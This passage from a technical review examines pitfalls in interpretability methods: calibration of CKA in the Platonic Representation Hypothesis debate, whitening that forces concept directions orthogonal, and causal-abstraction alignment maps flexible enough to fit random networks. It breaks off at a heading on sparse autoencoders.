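Shuffling also leaves the trained weights in place, so it doesn't test whether training produced the similarity. Two untrained networks could pass the shuffling test when given the same photographs, because random layers tend to keep similar photographs close together. In one simulation by Gröger and colleagues, unrelated random networks with shared inputs had a calibrated CKA of zero, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no groups of similar items to preserve. To rule out random layers as the source of the similarity on real data, researchers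 need to compare the trained networks with networks that have random weights.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections matter for *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a prominent paper proposing that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. According to their project page, the words "apple" and "orange" should then be about as similar in a language model as pictures of the two fruits are in a vision model.

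To test this, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They compared the activations using ten nearest neighbours and reported the highest score over all layer pairs. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, or 16 times the level expected by chance, and they left open whether this was strong or weak alignment.

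CKA had shown only a very weak trend in their early experiments, and their main evidence did not rely on it. They argued that CKA is too strict for the purpose because it also compares how similar unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, are in each network.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models, whose widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times as many. For each score, they calculated the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

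| Similarity score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of score, so the dispute is about whether similarity grows with capability. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global similarity largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. They also found that models increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods.

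Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but other researchers have challenged both parts of this conclusion. In a separate objection, *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence of convergence but argues that scores based only on relations between inputs cannot support the Platonic interpretation.

### How local is the agreement that survives?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1% of the dataset, which may be a fairly broad neighbourhood. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidate neighbours to 15 million. For one pair of models, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable as the dataset grew when they used the closest 1% of it instead of ten neighbours.

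Koepke and colleagues explain the fall with the example of a car. In a small dataset, its neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, its neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car in the language model. On this view, the models represent broad categories similarly but organise the details differently. They also found that the upward trend levels off for more recent language models.

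Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed k in a larger dataset tests agreement over shorter distances, so the fall is at least partly due to a change of scale. But their own measurements suggest that it also reflects real differences in fine detail between vision and language models. When they increased a dataset from 256 to 16,384 images, the ten-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The score between language models that differed only in their random starting weights hardly changed, so a larger dataset doesn't have to lower the score.

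*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, since CKA covers the whole dataset but also depends on distances. As a global score without distances, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links common to both models' trees still grew with capability after calibration, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

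This score separates agreement about links from agreement about distances, but it is weaker evidence of global convergence than it seems. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links the models share, so the new score mostly measures the same thing as a one-neighbour score. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but their agreement showed no clear trend with model size.

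### Whether calibration removed a real trend

Calibrating a maximum can also overcorrect. Suppose a small model's highest CKA is 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model's is 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20. Calibration gives 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 for the small model and 0.15/0.80 = 0.19 for the large one, which reverses their order. The higher threshold may come from a layer with a high effective dimension that wasn't involved in the large model's best match.

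Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models by measuring the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA with vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers from the middle or the end of the networks, the calibrated trend did not change sign in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

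Some of their results don't fully fit this explanation. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its sign if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it reversed again, to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends are also too uncertain to be strong evidence, because each covers only three model sizes.

The results for debiased CKA also conflict. Its baseline is zero for every layer, so calibration should hardly affect its trend. In the four families, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues saw the correlation fall from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. They pooled models from different families and ranked them by capability instead of size, which may explain part of the difference.

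More fundamentally, the trends depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cap unusually large values before scaling each activation vector to length 1. With this preparation, and after subtracting the chance level, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours. When Shi and colleagues left out the cap, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. So even the nearest-neighbour trend, which remained after calibration, can reverse for reasons unrelated to width or the search over layers.

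## Concept directions made orthogonal by the choice of coordinates

Rescaling activations can reverse a trend in similarity scores, and it can also make directions orthogonal. One common way of preparing a language model's output vectors makes most concept directions nearly orthogonal to each other, even when the concepts are made up.

### Angles that training does not fix

A language model's linear output layer has an output vector u for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product of u with the final activation. Many researchers think concepts correspond to directions among the output vectors. For example, the difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" should be parallel to the difference between those for "woman" and "man".

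It is natural to compare two such directions by the angle between them, but Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training doesn't determine this angle. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the transposed inverse of A, all the logits stay the same. Take two output vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and an activation of (2, 3). The logits are 2 and 5. The matrix

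A = [1 −1; 0 1]

turns the output vectors into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart, and the activation becomes (2, 5). The logits are still 2 and 5.

Park and colleagues therefore choose the coordinates on other grounds. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and sex do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes all such pairs perpendicular. To find one, they assume that learning one concept's value for a random vocabulary word gives no information about the other's. A whole family of inner products then qualifies, with one free number for each dimension. They have no principle for choosing among them, and use the simplest, the inverse of the output vectors' covariance matrix. This amounts to replacing each output vector with

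g = Cov(u)^(−1/2) × (u − mean of u)

and measuring angles as usual. The replacement is known as whitening. It gives the vectors a variance of 1 in every direction and removes all correlations between directions.

*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) proves that any k of the d principal directions carry exactly k/d of the whitened vectors' mean squared length. In the image models it examines, the leading directions carried 66% to 69% of the mean squared length before whitening. In CLIP, one of these models, the leading directions are 95 of 768, so whitening fixes their share at 12%.

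### The claim about hierarchies

In a follow-up, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to categories such as "animal". An ideal animal vector has the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with every other word. Otherwise, pushing the model towards animals would also favour dogs over cats. From this they prove that the vector for a parent category is perpendicular to the difference between a child's vector and its own:

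animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

It is also perpendicular to the difference between two children, such as mammal − bird. They further prove that a natural set of categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, forms a simplex, which generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron.

They tested the theory mainly on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. These included 593 noun categories with at least 50 words each. Their estimator finds a direction on which a category's words have large and nearly equal projections. They note that this direction is similar to the mean of the words' vectors.

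The cosine between the vectors child − parent and parent was close to zero across the hierarchy, but not when the whitening was left out. The paper's theory predicts this, because only a causal inner product should produce the right angles. But the result could also mean that whitening creates the right angles.

### Why an invented hierarchy fits

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the results are trivial in high dimensions. In the simplest case, the vocabulary has no more tokens than the space has dimensions, and whitening makes all the token vectors perpendicular to each other, whatever the model has learned.

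They illustrate this with six tokens, a to f, and some invented categories. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", the other three are "rubes", and a is a type of blegg called a "lant". Let every token vector have length 1, and represent each category by the mean of its token vectors:

blegg = (a + b + c)/3, lant = a

Then

blegg · lant = 1/3

blegg · blegg = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

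The parent is perpendicular to child − parent, as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy, and also to a − b, the difference between two of the parent's members. Any other grouping of the six tokens would give the same result.

Golechha and colleagues write the category vector as the sum a + b + c. The last product is then 1 − 3 = −2, so this relation fails. The objection holds if the category vector is instead the mean, which the original estimator resembles.

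Whitening also subtracts the average token vector, so the six vectors have a cosine of −0.2 with each other instead of 0. The subtraction changes blegg · lant and blegg · blegg by the same amount, so the difference is still zero.

### More tokens than dimensions

Gemma-2B has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues reply that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions.

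Whitening imposes a similar limit on a trained model's token vectors, even though they are not random. Because their covariance matrix is the identity, their mean squared length and the mean squared dot product over all pairs of tokens are both exactly d. A typical dot product is therefore √d, or 1/√d of the typical squared length. This ratio is the same for trained and untrained models of the same width. But it is an average, so related words can still have similar vectors.

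Near-perpendicularity alone doesn't produce the hierarchical relation. If the parent and child vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between child − parent and parent would be −0.71. The relation also requires the parent's words to include the child's. Suppose that a child has 50 words and its parent has those 50 and 150 others, and that all the word vectors are perpendicular with squared length d. Then

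child · parent = 50 × d/(50 × 200) = d/200

parent · parent = 200 × d/200² = d/200

and the difference is zero again. Park and colleagues give a general version of this derivation in an appendix. With random vectors instead of exactly perpendicular ones, the cosine varies around zero by about 0.02.

### Emotions, nonsense and random vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on three kinds of data that they thought should not produce the predicted geometry. They first tried emotion words, expecting joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but the plot showed much the same right angles as the plots for animals. They then tried five nonsense categories, each containing roughly 100 unrelated things, and these also produced right angles and simplices. The same shapes appeared when they kept the animal categories but replaced the trained output vectors with random ones.

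The emotion test is the weakest of the three. One of the original authors replied that the plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. Using the same word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and sadness − joy. The small positive cosine is consistent with the theory, which predicts that two kinds of emotion share a common component, not that opposites point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories and random vectors are harder to dismiss, because the categories have no semantic hierarchy and the vectors contain no learned information.

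In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 randomly placed points will almost certainly form a simplex. Similarly, three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. If the vectors to the points have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular, the distances between the points are nearly equal, so the simplex is nearly regular.

The size of the simplex is more informative than its existence. A researcher who drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary again got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The mean of 100 unrelated vectors is only about a tenth as long as each vector, whereas averaging related vectors preserves what they share.

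### What the shuffled baselines show

The original authors agreed that their first version lacked baselines, and they added several. In the most convincing one, they estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that a perfect member would score 1 and an unrelated word 0. These held-out words scored close to 1. When they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, which keeps the categories' sizes and overlaps but removes their meaning, the held-out words scored close to 0. Whitening cannot explain this difference, so words in the same category do share a direction that the model has learned.

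They also compared categories with the same parent, such as mammal and bird. The vectors for these categories were similar in the real model but nearly perpendicular after shuffling, so this similarity also exceeds the baseline.

The evidence for the hierarchical right angles is weaker, because one of the controls would have come out the same way with random vectors. Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from zero. They took this to suggest that the right angles are not just a by-product of high dimensions, but two unrelated vectors of equal length give −0.71 on this measure in any high-dimensional space.

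Park and colleagues also used shuffling as a stricter control. When they used all the words, the shuffled vectors gave cosines close to zero, as the real ones did. They accept that the overlap between parent and child explains this. They then estimated every category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed close to zero, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2. Park and colleagues concluded that the right angles do reflect meaning.

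A calculation shows where the −0.2 comes from. Suppose that a parent has 200 words, half of which belong to the child. The samples contain 140 and 70 words, with about 49 in common. If the word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, then

child · parent = 49/(70 × 140) = 0.0050

parent · parent = 1/140 = 0.0071

The products no longer cancel, and the cosine is −0.24. If all 200 words also share a component that accounts for a tenth of their squared length, that component adds 0.1 to both products, and the cosine moves to −0.06. The child's words in this example have nothing in common beyond what they share with the rest of the parent's words, yet the angle is close to 90°.

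So the 70% test shows that the parent's words share a direction, which the held-out words had already shown more directly. A near-zero cosine for each individual child also shows that the children share this direction about equally. This was not guaranteed, since birds could have been much more "animal" than fish. But the estimator favours this result because it is designed to find a direction along which all the parent's words have similar projections.

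### A simpler source for the same geometry

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accepted that the geometry is real and asked what produces it. They found that the tendency of two words to occur near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the WordNet hierarchy. In word vectors they built from this pattern alone, the cosines between child − parent and parent were close to zero, as they were in Gemma-2B. A model therefore doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to produce this geometry.

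Their theory also predicts, more specifically, that the direction in which the vectors vary most should be roughly the same for all the words in a hierarchy, and that the next should separate its broadest branches, such as plants from animals. Later directions should separate finer branches, such as birds from fish. They tested this on trees of 15 words by comparing the k leading directions in the theory with those in Gemma. Two unrelated sets of k directions would overlap by k/15 on average. The observed overlap was clearly larger than that, and larger than the overlap after shuffling the words. They report similar conclusions without whitening, which makes this ordering better evidence of learned structure than right angles that depend on the coordinates.

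### Steering as evidence

If a concept vector represents something the model uses, adding it to the model's activations should change the output in a specific way. Park and colleagues tested this at the final layer. They added the difference between the vectors for two parent categories, such as animal − plant, and measured how much the logits of words in one category rose relative to those of words in the other. They repeated the measurement for two child categories of the same parent, whose relative logits should not change. The table gives means and standard deviations over pairs of words.

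| Vector added | Change between the parents | Children compared | Change between the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant → animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal → reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid → solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal → food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist → contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete → player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The averages match the prediction, but the logit differences within individual pairs of child words still changed. A change of 1.2 multiplies the odds between two words by about 3.3.

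This experiment also depends on the geometry more than it seems to. The change is a dot product between the added vector and the difference of two output vectors, so it doesn't depend on the text. The same is true of TCAV scores just before a linear output layer.

They also estimated these vectors from the same words that they then tested. With random output vectors and two nonsense categories of m words each, adding the difference between their means, scaled to length 1, would change the logit difference by about

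√(2d/m)

because each word is part of its own category's mean. For 2,048 dimensions and 200 words, this is 4.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The average change for child categories would be zero. Without knowing how many plant and animal words there were, we can't tell whether 5.1 exceeds the baseline. Even for categories of 50 words, the smallest in the study, the formula gives only 9.1, so the 14.4 for scientists and contestants probably does reflect shared meaning.

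A more informative test would use held-out words and compare the effects with those of shuffled categories of the same size. Researchers could also add the vectors at earlier layers and check whether the generated text changes as intended.

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested what the low-variance directions of the output vectors do. Their role matters here because whitening gives them as much weight as the high-variance directions. The researchers took two parts of each concept vector, one along the 10% of directions with the highest variance and one along the 10% with the lowest. They steered models at four middle layers by adding each part separately, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting Wikipedia text. The high-variance part did more damage in four of five models. In one setting for Gemma-2-2B, it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction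 error, by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the low-variance part.

Acharya and colleagues excluded settings in which either part wrecked the model's predictions, but they chose this rule after running the experiment. They also didn't test whether the low-variance part still changed the concept, so the result is not yet evidence that steering works better with that part.

### The causal inner product in 2026

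Acharya and colleagues set out to use the causal inner product to transfer concept vectors from one language to another. They compared ordinary alignment with alignment after whitening, and built a null model for the whitening. The null model kept the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which determine how strongly whitening rescales each direction, but replaced the directions with random ones.

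Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat ordinary alignment in 50.3% of cases and the random version did so in 51.0%. The directions that Park's theory treats as meaningful gave no advantage. But neither version improved on ordinary alignment, so the theory had no benefit to explain. The result counts against using the inner product for alignment more than against the claim that it separates concepts.

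Acharya and colleagues also found that concept vectors taken from activations leaned towards the low-variance directions in all 17 models. Random vectors did too on the same measure, but the concept vectors leaned further in 13 of the 17 models.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the causal inner product to 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three multilingual models. It reports that the contrasts are largely separable, that deviations from separability reflect similarities between the languages, and that languages in the same family form simplex-like shapes. High dimensionality alone would make most unrelated contrasts nearly perpendicular and would make almost any small group of languages form a simplex.

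The deviations could be more informative, but their baseline isn't always zero. English → French and English → German both start from English, so if the three languages had random vectors of equal length, the cosine between the two contrasts would be 0.5. A cosine of 0.6 between them would therefore be weaker evidence of structure than a cosine of 0.2 between two contrasts with no language in common.

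## Causal explanations flexible enough to fit any network

The angle between two concept vectors depends on coordinates that the researcher chooses. To explain a whole computation, researchers often choose a function that translates the network's activations into the variables of an algorithm, which is more powerful than a choice of coordinates. The more flexible this function is, the less a good fit reveals about the network.

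### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Each intermediate variable of the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must affect the network's output as changing the variable would affect the algorithm's. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to describe activation patching, steering and several other methods in the same terms.

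A standard test case has two pairs of items. The answer is yes if both pairs contain matching items or if neither does. A natural algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), and then checks whether B₁ equals B₂. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network for this task. In a slightly simplified version, each item is 0 or 1 and the first layer has four units:

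h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum p = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and q = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The later layers compute

y = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)

and the answer is yes if y is zero or negative.

To test whether h₁ and h₂ stand for B₁, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the values of h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue.

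| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Source: (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1.98 | Yes |

Each run gives "no" on its own. But if the algorithm takes B₁ from the source and B₂ from the base, neither pair matches, so it predicts "yes", and the network also outputs "yes".

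A single swap is weak evidence. Copying h₃ and h₄ instead would also have produced a "yes" here, although they carry no information about the first pair. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With random items, it is 100% if h₁ and h₂ stand for B₁, and 50% if the researcher wrongly picks h₃ and h₄.

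### Alignment maps

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Geiger and co-authors trained a network on the same task and found no grouping of units that matched the algorithm. In later work, Geiger and colleagues report that rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal a match.

An alignment map is an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activation vector into new coordinates, each of which the researcher can assign to a variable. The researcher applies φ to the activations from both runs, copies the relevant coordinates from source to base, and applies the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activations. For example, suppose φ turns two activations (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). A base of (3, 1) becomes (4, 2) and a source of (1, 5) becomes (6, −4). Copying the first coordinate gives (6, 2), which corresponds to activations of (4, 2).

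Researchers usually find φ by distributed alignment search, which adjusts φ by gradient descent until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions. They then measure accuracy on new swaps. The search optimises the same quantity that the score measures, so the score's meaning depends on how much of the match φ can produce by itself.

### Why an unrestricted map always fits

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

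- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, and for each possible answer, some activation vector would make the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
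- The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption can fail because a ReLU discards negative numbers. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy it, if one ignores rounding.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with 16 possible inputs, an algorithm with one variable, and a layer with two units. If the inputs are numbered from 1 to 16, φ can send the activation vector for input k to (k, k). The first coordinate stands for the variable, and it determines the variable's value because it identifies the input.

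Copying the first coordinate from input 12 into a run on input 5 gives (12, 5), which no ordinary input produces. This pair identifies both the source and the base, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The inverse of φ can send (12, 5) to any unused activation vector, so we choose one that makes the rest of the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. Because networks are continuous, nearby vectors give the same answer, so there are always enough unused ones to keep φ invertible.

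Doing this for all 240 mixed pairs gives 100% accuracy. The map is then a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to read them out. A different algorithm for the same task would need a different table but would fit just as well.

The theorem does not apply to the hand-built network because the network's first layer loses information. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical activations, so no map at that layer can perfectly match an algorithm whose variable is the first item.

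The philosophers Putnam and Searle raised a similar problem, arguing that a physical system can trivially implement a program if computation is defined loosely. A common reply was that the system's causal structure must also mirror the program's. Causal abstraction imposes this requirement, but the theorem shows that it isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

### Perfect scores on random weights

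Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such a map, which an existence proof doesn't show. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units on the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, accuracy for the two-step algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network the two comparisons were accessible. With a nonlinear map, a ten-layer invertible neural network, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. Even when the original network's weights were random, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

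One algorithm, which stores the first item and makes all the comparisons at the end, didn't fit in practice. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. When the researchers reduced the training data from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, a nonlinear map matched more than 99% of the swaps it was trained on, apparently because it could memorise a small lookup table but not a large one.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is Anna. The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on models of every size with random weights. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the maps still fitted them after training, though less well. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network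 performs the task correctly.

Linear maps tracked learning much better. For the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly along with the model's during training and approached 100% only at the end. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have supplied part of the solution.

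This problem comes from the flexibility of the explanation rather than a particular type of layer. Choosing another layer therefore won't fix it, as it would the collapse of TCAV scores before a linear output layer. Because the null baseline depends on the type of map as well as the network, a researcher who uses a flexible map should fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights.

### Restricting the map

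The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues treat implementation as relative to a class of permitted maps, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies the class. One argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information. Another is that they have worked for many tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and grammar. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Current research still assumes linearity. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses a low-rank linear map to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

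Some smaller recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences are exceptions. They store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size, which a linear map can't separate. If a linear search fails, the researcher doesn't know whether the variable is missing or encoded in some other way. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

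Even a simple map can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two internal bits. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing reads it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from the four items. A map can define B₁ as D₁ and set B₂ to 1 when D₁ equals D₂. B₂ then correctly records whether the second pair matches. Changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed requires changing D₂ too, so the answer changes as it would in the two-step algorithm, even though D₁ has no influence on the answer in the circuit.

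Another proposal is to restrict the algorithms. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests taking them from linguistic theory, for example from rules of phonology or syntax. This would rule out arbitrary hypotheses, but an unrestricted map would still fit every hypothesis that remained.

### Linear maps can also invent a variable

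*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, weakened the case for linear maps. It shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output.

Their example is an invented rule of grammar, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". Suppose a layer has a coordinate g for gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a coordinate n for number, where a negative value leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for both. Take the linear map

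u = g, w = n − g

For "man", u = −1 and w = 0. If we copy u = 1 from "woman" and keep w = 0, then g = 1 and n = w + g = 1, so the network now predicts "are". The swap seems to show that gender controls the verb, although n never depended on g.

The researchers found such a map for Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear map on just two coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but could not align the features consistently. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove that, under stricter conditions, rotations can create parasite features.

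The invented grammar rule is implausible, but the same technique also produced a plausible result. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one hypothesis is that it uses a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum to the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable. The slightly more flexible map found one that passed the test, but the same method could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no normal method of addition would do.

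Makelov, Geiger and others described a special case of this in 2024, where the direction that separates the inputs is disconnected from the output. In a reply, another group including Geiger argued that using such a direction doesn't necessarily make an explanation unfaithful, and that the explanation can still predict and control the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that parasite features control the output, but object to inferring that the network uses them in its normal operation.

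### New inputs and other interventions

The proof's lookup table works only for inputs it covers, so testing on new inputs is a natural safeguard. In the main Pythia experiments, Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new sentences, but these could contain names the maps had been trained on. When they used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights, while on the trained model a nonlinear map was still perfectly accurate and a linear one fairly accurate. The stricter test therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one even with a flexible map.

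Parasite features can pass this kind of test, because their maps also worked on held-out prompts. Detecting them requires other interventions. Ordinary swaps use only values that the network produces for some input or after earlier swaps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space that their map had found. With a genuine feature, the grammatical number of a subject and its verb, each input's activations lay in the region that produced that input's answer. With the parasite features, the inputs' activations lay in a neutral region and were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other.

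They also deleted the two dimensions supposedly used for carrying. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs of dimensions. The drop is larger than the usual variation between random pairs (a standard deviation of 0.13 points), but it is tiny for a variable that many sums should need. The model might have compensated for the loss, so deletion isn't conclusive by itself.

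Widening the range of inputs can expose other errors. A LessWrong post, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, constructs a valid abstraction of a small model whose two inputs are always equal. Once the inputs can differ, the abstraction makes a wrong prediction.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even with simple maps and a network that performs its task, an explanation may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a". Both give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

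The network was small enough for an extensive search. The researchers first tried assigning the variables of two candidate algorithms to every group of units. They found 159 assignments with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They then searched for circuits, which are subsets of the units and connections that reproduce the network's answers on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of their units as logic gates, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

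As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement. If two units carry the same value, assigning a variable to one or the other counts as two explanations, although the network may just have a spare copy. XOR also has only four basic inputs, which puts few constraints on an explanation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the count. But redundancy doesn't explain why two different algorithms fit perfectly. The problem also occurs outside logic gates. The last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can list all the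 circuits in a large language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the sparsest circuit, but this still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that a different algorithm should be rejected because its circuit has one extra unit. Hypothesis tests for circuits also can't identify a single explanation if several circuits pass.

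They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions but posit different underlying entities. That depends on the explanation's purpose. Any of the 159 assignments is enough for changing the network's output in the ways already tested, but they can't show which steps the network uses to compute XOR.

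## Feature dictionaries that score well on untrained language models

A researcher must propose an algorithm before using an alignment map, but not before using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE splits activations into thousands of features, and the researcher then works out what each one means. Several standard scores for these features are only slightly lower when the language model has random weights instead of trained ones, or when some of the SAE's own weights are fixed at random values. These findings come from experiments on particular models. Nobody has proved that the scores must be equal, and other scores clearly distinguish the trained systems from the random ones.

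### How an SAE describes an activation

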